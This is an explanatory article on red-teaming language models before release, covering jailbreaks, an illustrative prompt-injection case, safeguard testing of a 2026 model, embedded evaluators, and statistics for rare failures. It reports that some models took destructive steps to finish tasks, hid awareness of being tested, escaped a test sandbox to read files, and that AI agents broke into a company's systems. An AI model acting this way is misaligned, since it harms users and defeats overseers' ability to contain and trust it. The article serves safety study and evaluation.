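# Red teaming before release and the view that AI model safety is probabilistic

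## Red teaming, jailbreaks and what "probabilistic safety" means

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find its failures before others do. Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, red-team new models before release. They pay specialists, and increasingly use other AI models, to coax the new model into doing things it should refuse. They also look for bad behavior that nobody asked for. They fix much of what they find, then release the model knowing that some attacks will still work. Probabilistic safety, the view behind that decision, holds that a model can be safe even if it sometimes fails. Its safety depends on how likely failures are, how much an attacker must spend to cause one, and how bad the result would be.

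### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in the name to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that Prussian army officers trained on early in the 19th century. Blue pieces represented the Prussian side and red pieces the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a think tank, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. In computer security, "tiger teams" attacked the Multics operating system for the US Air Force in 1971, according to the CyberWire, a cybersecurity news outlet. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* begins its account of the digital era later, with the National Security Agency's red teams of the 1980s. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now defines a red team as a group authorized to simulate attacks on an organization's systems, WTOP (2026)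 reports.

Red teaming began as a way to question a plan's assumptions, including whether to go ahead at all. Majumdar and colleagues think that in AI it has mostly been reduced to testing finished models for flaws, and the early work on language models supports their view.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft has had an AI red team since 2018, though at first it worked mainly on conventional security flaws and on fooling older kinds of machine learning. Red teaming of chatbots followed in 2022. That February, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) described using one model to attack another, a chatbot built on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher. Gopher also served as the attacker and wrote half a million questions. The chatbot answered them, and a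 smaller model trained to recognize offensive language classified the answers. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden result, was 3.7 percent, or 18,444 questions. The researchers then rewarded the attacking model for every offensive reply it drew. In the most aggressive version, the rate rose above 40 percent, but 78 percent of the questions now contained the word "invisible". The attacker had found one weakness and kept exploiting it, so the higher rate reflects the narrow range of attacks as much as the chatbot's behavior.

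For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers to talk chatbots into saying harmful things. The study collected 38,961 attacks, about 80 percent of them from some 50 workers. At each turn of an attack, the workers also marked which of two answers was worse. The researchers trained a scoring model on those judgments and used it to make other chatbots safer. Chatbots trained this way with reinforcement learning were harder to attack the larger they were, while plain language models were not.

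From August 2022, OpenAI recruited outside researchers and professionals to test GPT-4, in fields from chemistry and nuclear risk to law and education. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry's own safety body, gives their number as 41 in *What is Red Teaming?* They worked on early versions of the model and on versions with safeguards still being developed. OpenAI conceded in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that the testing did not comprehensively evaluate all possible risks.

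Most of this early work tested what users could get a model to produce. Developers now also test what a model does on its own. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company has teams of its strongest models try to escape the closed environment in which it trains them, by reaching the live internet or by contacting other AI agents they should be cut off from.

### Benchmarks and capability evaluations

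A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Every model faces the same questions, which makes comparison easy, but the questions cover only harms that somebody has already thought of. A red team can change its approach after each answer and look for unfamiliar harms. For example, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that testers of GPT-4o's speech mode found that the model would sometimes reply in an imitation of the user's own voice. A benchmark probably wouldn't have tested for this before anyone had heard it happen. The paper also describes turning what human testers find into automated tests that OpenAI can rerun on later models.

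A capability evaluation measures what a model can do with its safeguards off. Developers use it to decide how much protection a model needs. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains that developers set capability thresholds, assess whether a model has reached one, and add safeguards if it has and could enable serious harm without them.

In practice, red teaming and capability testing overlap. Over six months in 2023, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts to learn how far its models could help someone cause biological harm, and it taught the experts how to get around the models' refusals. Anthropic counted this as red teaming, though it was testing capability. The Frontier Model Forum, which includes the case in its survey, acknowledges that it is unclear what the term covers. It is still useful to separate what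 a model can do from whether its safeguards hold, because a safeguard failure does little damage if the model has no dangerous capabilities, and a model that has them may be tolerable if its safeguards hold.

### Safeguards and ways around them

A safeguard is anything that makes harmful use or harmful behavior less likely. In refusal training, the developer trains the model on examples until it declines certain requests. A classifier flags or blocks harmful requests and answers, and can be either a separate AI system or a detector that reads the model's internal signals. Developers also limit who gets access and monitor how people use the model.

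A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it does what its safeguards should prevent. Suppose a bakery puts an AI assistant on its website to answer baking questions, but wants to keep its own cake recipes secret. It trains the model to decline requests for them and adds a classifier that blocks any answer resembling one. The classifier will sometimes block a harmless answer about ordinary sponge cake, which is a false positive. One customer discovers an odd phrasing that produces only the lemon cake recipe. This is a narrow jailbreak, which works for one specific behavior. Another customer finds a wording that can be reused to get any of the secret recipes, which makes it a universal jailbreak because it works for a whole class of forbidden behavior.

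Prompt injection can work through a well-behaved customer. Somebody hides a line in an online review that tells AI systems to recommend a rival shop. When a customer asks the assistant to summarize the bakery's reviews, the assistant treats the hidden line as an instruction. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the same scheme with an assistant that summarizes email, and they say it works because language models have trouble telling instructions apart from the material they are reading. If the assistant instead deleted a bad review because that seemed helpful, with no attacker involved, the misbehavior would have started with the model.

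Testers decide for themselves how many harmful requests a jailbreak must work on to count as universal. The research nonprofit FAR.AI, in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about one of the company's recent models, describes a universal jailbreak as a prompt that unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviors, and gives no numerical cutoff. A statement that testers found no universal jailbreak therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition they used.

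### One prompt, many answers

Even a jailbreak that works may not work every time. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *T* is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can usually change. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches one, so the software almost always picks it. Random choices early in an answer can strongly affect the rest, since an answer that happens to begin with an apology will probably go on to refuse. The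 same model can therefore refuse a prompt once and answer it in full the next time.

The elicitation probability of a prompt is the chance that a single answer from the model shows the unwanted behavior. If that chance is 1 in 100 and the tries are independent, a person who sends the prompt 100 times has a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, of seeing the behavior at least once. Ganguli and colleagues showed their crowdworkers two answers per turn so that each attempt had two chances to elicit unwanted behavior.

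Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much a model's answers to the same request vary. The study put 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds. Another model labeled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18 to 28 percent of the requests. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, 5.1 percent of requests got differing labels at temperature zero and 23.6 percent did at the highest temperature. Larsen attributes the unexpected variation at temperature zero to rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic and to mistakes by the labeling model.

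These were small models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters and no classifiers around them, so the percentages do not apply to the leading commercial systems. The inconsistency was also concentrated in requests where the harm is debatable. Responses to requests for copyrighted text varied by far the most, while responses to requests about self-harm hardly varied. Whatever the exact percentages, testers can learn little from a single refusal of a borderline prompt, because the model may comply with the same prompt on another try.

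### Three meanings of "probabilistic"

Writers who call AI safety probabilistic do not always mean this kind of randomness. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* describes safeguards as working in a "subjective, probabilistic modality", which might mean that they behave randomly, are fallible, or both. The word has at least three uses, which call for different remedies.

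Random output is the simplest of them. Testers can estimate how often a given prompt produces the unwanted behavior by sending it many times.

Repeating the same prompts leaves testers uncertain about how a model will respond to prompts nobody has tried. Perez and colleagues wrote in 2022 that if no test case draws out harmful behavior, that is evidence of low risk "on the distribution of tested cases". *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extends such evidence with a method for predicting the risk across 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, and 86 percent of its forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. However, the forecasts can be sensitive to the choice of test queries, and an attacker has good reason to choose prompts unlike them.

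The third use concerns the cost of an attack. Security engineers rarely expect to make a break-in impossible, so they try to make it cost more than it is worth. Bullwinkel and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI, as does the NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev. In Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026), his goal is a state where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks models by how much an attacker would have to pay for a reliable jailbreak.

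Removing the randomness from sampling would not remove all this uncertainty. With the temperature at zero and exactly repeatable arithmetic, every prompt would have one answer, and its elicitation probability would be either 0 or 1. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵⁰ prompts that are just 50 tokens long. Although most are gibberish, there are still far more sensible ones than any team could try, so the testers would not know which untried prompts fail. The developer would still rely on classifiers and monitoring to make the search for a failing prompt long and expensive. In one respect the attacker would be better off, because a jailbreak that worked once would work every time until the developer changed something.

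Protection can also come from the effort an attack takes, even when nothing about the attack is random or unknown. A developer might know for certain that a particular jailbreak exists and works on every try, and also that finding it takes an expert six months. Those six months are then the only protection. When misbehavior starts with the model, there may be no outside attacker for whom the developer could make an attack harder. Safety then depends on how often the model misbehaves over a great many tasks, and on whether monitoring and containment limit the damage.

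Probabilistic safety is the view that developers can estimate and reduce the risk of failure in all these respects, and can responsibly release a model while some failures remain. On this view, a clean test does not prove that a model is free of failures, and release should not require that it be, since perhaps no developer can currently meet that standard. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic suspects this is the case for jailbreaks. The view does not specify how much remaining risk is too much.

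## How a red-team campaign is run before release

A red-team campaign starts with a list of harms and ends with a public document. In between, the developer decides what counts as a failure, gives testers some version of the model, grades what they find, fixes what it can and tests again. The steps overlap in practice, and developers sometimes release a model while testers are still working, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report of more than 300 pages published with the model, describes the testing in enough detail to follow most of the steps.

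Fable 5 has the same parameters as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners. Mythos 5 was the best model Anthropic had evaluated at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the company thought it could significantly help a well-resourced group develop biological or chemical weapons. Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers that detect requests in these areas. When one triggers in Anthropic's apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic therefore had to test how dangerous the model was without the classifiers and how hard the classifiers were to bypass.

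### Choosing the harms and defining failure

For each area of testing, Ahmad and colleagues suggest that planners ask what the risk is, who would cause it and whom it would harm. OpenAI staff usually draw up the first list of areas, because they have seen the early results, and outside experts then add to it. Microsoft's red team, as Bullwinkel and colleagues describe it, works backward from the possible damage to the attacks that could cause it. It also records whom the testers are imitating in each operation, such as a scammer or an ordinary user who means no harm. The most common mistake in the resulting test plan is leaving something out. Partly for that reason, OpenAI gives some testers open-ended instructions.

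For cybersecurity, Anthropic planned for attackers who write their own software around the model or run several AI agents together. It wrote a series of offensive tasks, such as exploiting a vulnerability, building ransomware or taking over a target system. It chose tasks that two older models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, could usually complete, so if testers could not get Fable 5 to finish one, the likely reason was the safeguards rather than a lack of ability.

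In this campaign, a narrow jailbreak completed one of the tasks, and a universal jailbreak unlocked most or all of them. To pass, the classifiers did not have to be perfect, but Anthropic expected them to survive "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". The standard does not specify, for example, how many experts would take part, what access they would have, or whether a single harmful answer counts as a breach or only a completed attack does.

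A further difficulty in cybersecurity is that the same action can be a crime or somebody's job. Anthropic's framework for rating jailbreaks lists penetration testing and bug bounties among the activities it expects Fable 5 to block, although security professionals do both every day. Only the person's identity and authorization separate the legitimate case from the harmful one, so a tester who gets past the block may have obtained only routine security work. SecurityWeek reported that, soon after the release, Anthropic was disputing an outsider's claim to have jailbroken the model.

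### Which version the testers get

Testers who receive a model before its developer adds safeguards can learn what it is capable of, but the model is often awkward to use and behaves differently from the final product. With some safeguards in place, they can test refusals but not the whole system. Only the released product has all the safeguards, including the monitoring that gets abusive accounts banned, but by then the public also has access to it. Ahmad and colleagues describe these trade-offs and warn that findings from an early version may be out of date by release.

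Anthropic used several versions of its models for red teaming. The biologists and chemists who probed for weapons risks worked with an earlier snapshot of Mythos 5 that had its harmlessness safeguards removed. Anthropic did not compare that snapshot directly with the final model, but expected the two to have about the same dangerous abilities. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, received early snapshots to test for hacking ability and the final launch version of Fable 5's safeguards to try to break.

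Most of the outside contractors attacked Opus 4.8, fitted with very similar safeguards, instead of Fable 5. The safeguards differ somewhat because their first layer is a probe of the model's internal signals, and Anthropic has to train a separate probe for each model. Failed attacks on Opus 4.8 are therefore good evidence that the design works, but weaker evidence about Fable 5's own probe.

The interface also affects what testers can do. A programming interface lets them automate their attacks, while a chat window shows them what ordinary users will see. In the Fable 5 bug bounty, which pays outsiders for successful attacks, participants had no programming interface to the model and could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic cites both restrictions as reasons to be cautious about the results.

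### Who does the testing

Company staff can start earliest and know the system best. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved people from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards. The weakness of an internal team is that it shares the assumptions of the colleagues who built the defenses and works to the same launch date.

Contracted experts bring knowledge the company lacks or experience in breaking models. Anthropic hired the consulting firm Deloitte to assemble specialists in biological defense, and it gave the cyber tasks to security firms including Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and ALICE. Ahmad and colleagues point out that experts often have research or business interests of their own, so early access to a model gives them a head start on competitors.

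Government institutes have national-security expertise and their own test facilities. AISI ran Mythos 5 against simulated computer networks, and in 6 of 10 attempts the model completed an entire attack on one of them, a mock corporate network with no active defenders. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The team found two conventional security flaws, which it first thought were useless to an attacker because other protections blocked them. It then combined them with an attack that hijacked the AI agent, and this worked about half the time. The combined attack could have let an attacker control the computers the agent had access to in that session and impersonate the user on websites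 where the user was logged in. Specialists in only software security or only AI might well have missed this combination. CAISI had early access to learn how the product was built, but it attacked the version that was already public.

Nonprofits can check a developer's conclusions without selling it anything. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced models, tested whether Mythos 5 could automate AI research. Its findings matched Anthropic's view that the model was far from able to replace the company's researchers.

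Bounty programs bring in more testers, and a wider variety of them, but these testers may give up when the prizes look out of reach. Anthropic's private bounty on Fable 5 was so hard that the company continued it by paying participants by the hour, partly to keep them interested.

### Attacking, by hand and by program

People are better at inventing an attack, and programs are better at trying thousands of variations on it. OpenAI combines the two by having people write the first attacks and a model generate more from them. Microsoft's red team also automates much of its work, but Bullwinkel and colleagues insist that people still have to judge which risks matter and whether an answer is harmful in context.

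Anthropic built its automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 without refusal training. In each run, the attacker pursued one cyber task for up to 400 turns. It could split the task into innocent-looking pieces and rewind whenever the classifiers blocked it. It got Opus 4.7 to complete 73 percent of the tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57 percent, both with their ordinary safeguards. It got Fable 5 to complete 5 percent.

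The table sets that result beside the main outside tests of the cyber safeguards, as Anthropic reported them at launch.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |
| UK AISI | Fable 5, launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single harmful questions within hours; later, some multi-step attacks, but no reliable way to complete a long one |
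| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8, similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two narrow jailbreaks, no universal one |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8, similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack, about five on another method | A working browser exploit and some simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5, launch safeguards | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No harmful single-question request answered |

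The remaining contractors had less success. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get the model to write ransomware and failed. ALICE found that the classifiers treated borderline requests inconsistently, but it could not complete any of the tasks.

The amount of effort predicts the results poorly. Bounty hunters spent about 1,000 hours and found two narrow jailbreaks on the easier tasks, while AISI's specialists found a jailbreak for single questions within their first day. The unnamed partner's clean result is less impressive next to AISI's, since it came from testing jailbreaks that were already public, which any developer has had the chance to defend against. Skill and access seem to have mattered more than the amount of effort. AISI cautioned that its results were interim and that its hours should not be used to compare the strength of Fable 5's safeguards with others, because it had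 to adapt its methods to long agent tasks as it went.

Whether Fable 5 met Anthropic's standard depends on what counts as a breach. If one harmful answer is enough, the safeguards lasted a few hours. If the attacker must reliably complete a long operation, the safeguards were still holding after AISI's two or three days of testing, but AISI was still adapting its attack to long operations when the model went on sale. Anthropic concluded that the safeguards were extremely difficult, though not impossible, to jailbreak, which seems fair for long attacks but too generous for single questions.

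### Grading the results

After testers submit their transcripts, someone has to decide which ones show a failure. OpenAI asks each tester to record the prompt and the answer, the type of harm, a severity rating and the reasons for the rating. Staff then check whether an existing policy forbids the behavior. Sometimes none does, and the company has to decide what it wants the model to do. Ahmad and colleagues expect grading to become harder as models improve, because fewer people will know enough to tell whether an expert-level answer is dangerous.

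Anthropic's weapons tests show how weak the evidence can be even when experts grade the results. One trial measured uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what people could already do with other tools. Seven chemists with doctorates used the model, three used only the internet, and outside specialists graded the results. The group with the model did better, but the comparison group had only three people. In a biology exercise, experts used the model to develop catastrophic scenarios and then rated the feasibility of their own scenarios.

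A pass-or-fail result can also hide how far an attack got. On ExploitBench, a benchmark of attacks on the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns of work.

Misbehavior that starts with the model needs different tests. Anthropic had AI models stage large numbers of situations in which Mythos 5 might misbehave. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive steps to finish a user's task, and its internal signals indicated that it registered these steps as transgressions. It also often recognized that it was being tested, sometimes without saying so in its written reasoning, so its good behavior in tests may not fully carry over to ordinary use. In the later system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic discloses that an external partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its closed test environment to read files outside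 it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

### Fixing, retesting and publishing

Anyone who obtains a report of a working jailbreak can use the jailbreak, so Ahmad and colleagues recommend strictly controlling who sees the findings. The developer then tries to fix the problem and similar ones. In 2022, for example, testers of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 got sexual images past its filters by describing things that look like the blocked content, and OpenAI strengthened the filters before release. Anthropic trained Fable 5's cyber classifiers in repeated rounds, each time adding new attacks from its automated attackers.

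Some fixes reach only users of Anthropic's own app, because Anthropic dealt with several weaknesses, including some in child safety, by changing the standing instructions that the model receives there. In long test conversations about child safety, Fable 5 responded appropriately 96 percent of the time in the app and 88 percent through the programming interface with no such instructions. Other companies that build products on Fable 5 have to write comparable instructions themselves, which Anthropic encourages.

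When OpenAI retested DALL-E 3 in 2023, GPT-4 wrote many variations on the attack prompts that had worked, and a classifier checked whether the system now refused or safely rewrote them. Such a retest covers only old attacks and close variations on them. Trajectory Labs had developed its browser exploit against an earlier version of Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic's changes broke the exploit, but the firm got it working again in five days.

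The system card is the last step, though developers keep editing it. On June 11 Anthropic rewrote its description of one group of safeguards because it had changed how those safeguards worked. Two weeks later it corrected the summary, which had called the risk from the model's own misbehavior "low", to say "very low", as the body of the report did. Scores are hard to compare even between Anthropic's own cards, because the company updates its test questions and then scores the older models again. Comparing cards from different companies is harder still, and independent testers who run the same attacks on several models provide a better comparison.

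### Evaluators inside the company

Outside testers usually get brief, remote access to a model, on terms the developer sets. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it received the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

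Pressure for deeper access grew after July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers, two of them from METR, got six days on site to investigate. They had so much material that they had AI agents do much of the analysis, though they considered the agents' judgment significantly worse than a human researcher's.

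In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that these evaluators could observe a model during training, question staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. A red team that receives a nearly finished model cannot do these things.

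Anthropic's arrangement with METR began in October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have more restrictive terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

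Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Anthropic's partnership with the consulting company Accenture may strain that principle, since Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years.

Redactions can matter a lot even without a veto. In November METR published a separate review of how fast Anthropic's AI development was speeding up, based on internal data and interviews with staff. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the review found Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration, but that redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's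 work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster.

OpenAI named four assessors on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks are narrower than METR's at Anthropic:

- A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains.
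- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a narrower job than the broad survey it had proposed.
- Transluce will spend six weeks, from early December, reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behavior.
- Goodfire will analyze the internal workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

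OpenAI keeps considerable control over what the public will learn. It may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. The commentator thezvi quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, a principle it set out in September. A short delay is common in computer security and protects users while the developer works on a fix, but a long one could keep a finding from the public until after the release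 it concerns.

*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reports that, according to critics, only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

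Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment for the work. It will publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and the unredacted report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

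## What a test with no failures can show

Some of the testers who attacked Claude Fable 5's safeguards found no jailbreak. This result cannot show that the failure rate is zero, but under certain conditions it puts an upper limit on the rate. The usual way of calculating that limit is best known from medicine, where surgeons have the same problem when a new operation has gone well for every patient so far.

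### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on an unknown share *p* of requests, and testers send it *n* requests that are independent of one another. Each request passes with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a clean run would be a remarkable coincidence. By convention, statisticians look for the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

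(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who read about complication rates of zero or have not yet had a disaster themselves, and advised using it for samples larger than 30. The exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), is slightly lower. After 30 clean tests, it is 9.5 percent, while the rule of three gives 10 percent.

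After 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If the model then receives a million similar requests a day, that rate would mean 300 failures daily. This is an upper bound, and the real number could be zero. The testers know only that a model with a higher failure rate would have failed at least once in more than 95 percent of such test runs. To lower the bound to one failure a day, they would need 3 million clean tests.

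By the same reasoning, the chance of at least one failure in *n* requests after release is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that fails once in 100,000 requests has a 90 percent chance of passing all of 10,000 tests. At a million requests a day, it will fail about ten times daily, and the chance of a day with no failures is about 1 in 22,000.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often models with various failure rates would pass tests of various sizes. The smallest test in this selection has 520 prompts, the same number as AdvBench, a widely used public benchmark of harmful requests.

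| True failure rate | Clean run in 520 tests | Clean run in 10,000 tests | Clean run in 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Kaur rejects some critics' view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless, and for common failures the arithmetic supports Kaur. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model fails on 1 percent of requests or 0.5 percent. Passing all 520 tests multiplies the odds in favor of the lower rate by (0.995/0.99)⁵²⁰, or about 14. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1 and 0.05 percent, the same result multiplies the odds by only 1.3. A single failure in the 520 tests would have shifted the odds more, by a factor of about 1.5 toward the higher rate. A benchmark of this size is therefore good evidence about failures that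 happen once in a hundred requests, but very weak evidence about those that happen once in ten thousand.

### The same request, 10,000 times

Testers can run many independent tests by sending the same request repeatedly, since the model samples each answer separately. Even a model's usual response can be hard to judge from one answer. Larsen found that a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B disagreed with the model's majority response for about 7.5 percent of requests, and that using three answers per request reduced the disagreement to about 5 percent. Finding a response that the model almost never gives requires many more answers.

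In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, without jailbreaks, 10,000 times each to five small open-weight models. A separate model graded the answers. For comparison, they also collected one answer per request with the randomness turned off. The table shows the share of requests that drew a harmful answer.

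| Model | Single answer, no randomness | At least once in 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

On the single-answer test, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe. With repeated sampling, Llama at first gives harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen, but to more after about 1,000 samples per request. A test with few samples can therefore rank two models in the wrong order and understate the risk from both.

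The right-hand column uses a very strict standard, because a request that draws one harmful answer in 10,000 counts the same as a request that draws one half the time. This standard is also very sensitive to grading errors. If the grader mistook 1 in 10,000 harmless answers for harmful ones, that alone would make about 63 percent of the requests appear to succeed. The results for Olmo suggest that the grader was more accurate than this. Even if the grader was wrong about every Olmo answer it marked harmful, its error rate would be about 2 in 100,000, and errors at that rate would explain only about 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 74 percentage points. This assumes that the grader is equally accurate on both models' answers. The increase for Llama is probably mostly real, but the exact figure is unreliable.

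### Importance sampling

Sending 313 requests 10,000 times each means generating and grading more than 3 million answers per model. Angell and colleagues reduce the work with importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events. They take their samples from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers much more often, then correct for the alteration. If *p*(*x*) is the probability that the original model writes answer *x*, and *q*(*x*) the probability that the altered one does, the estimate from *k* answers is

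(1/*k*) Σᵢ [*p*(*x*ᵢ) / *q*(*x*ᵢ)] · *h*(*x*ᵢ)

where *h* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. Each harmful answer counts for less than one whole failure if the altered model was more likely to write it than the original.

Suppose the original model has only one possible harmful answer to a request and gives it once in 10,000 tries, while the altered model gives it half the time. Testers count each harmful answer from the altered model as 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. Among 500 answers from the altered model, about 250 will be harmful, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the original model's rate. With 500 answers from the original model, the testers would have had a 95 percent chance of seeing no harmful answers.

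On the benchmark, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling to match its results. It also worked when Angell and colleagues used it to estimate how often two of the models would, without an attacker's prompting, flatter a user or invent facts in reply to ordinary but leading questions. The reduction in answers needed was larger for rarer behavior. The method requires access to the model's parameters, so a developer can use it on its own model, but an outside tester with only a chat window cannot.

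Angell and colleagues left out of the comparison any request for which 10,000 plain samples had produced no harmful answer, since they had nothing to compare the estimates with. Even when 10 of 10,000 answers are harmful, the true rate could be anywhere between about 0.5 and 1.8 in a thousand. The paper also reports some far smaller probabilities, including one of 5 in a trillion, but 10,000 plain samples could not confirm them.

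Importance sampling can also go badly wrong without any visible sign. Suppose the original model has a second harmful answer, which it gives 3 times in 10,000, but the altered model gives it only once in 100,000. A sample of 500 will almost certainly miss it, and the estimate will be 1 in 10,000 when the true rate is 4 in 10,000. If the second answer does appear, it counts as 0.0003/0.00001, or 30 failures, and the estimate jumps to about 6 percent. The method is correct on average over many repetitions, but a developer who runs it once will nearly always get a number that is too low.

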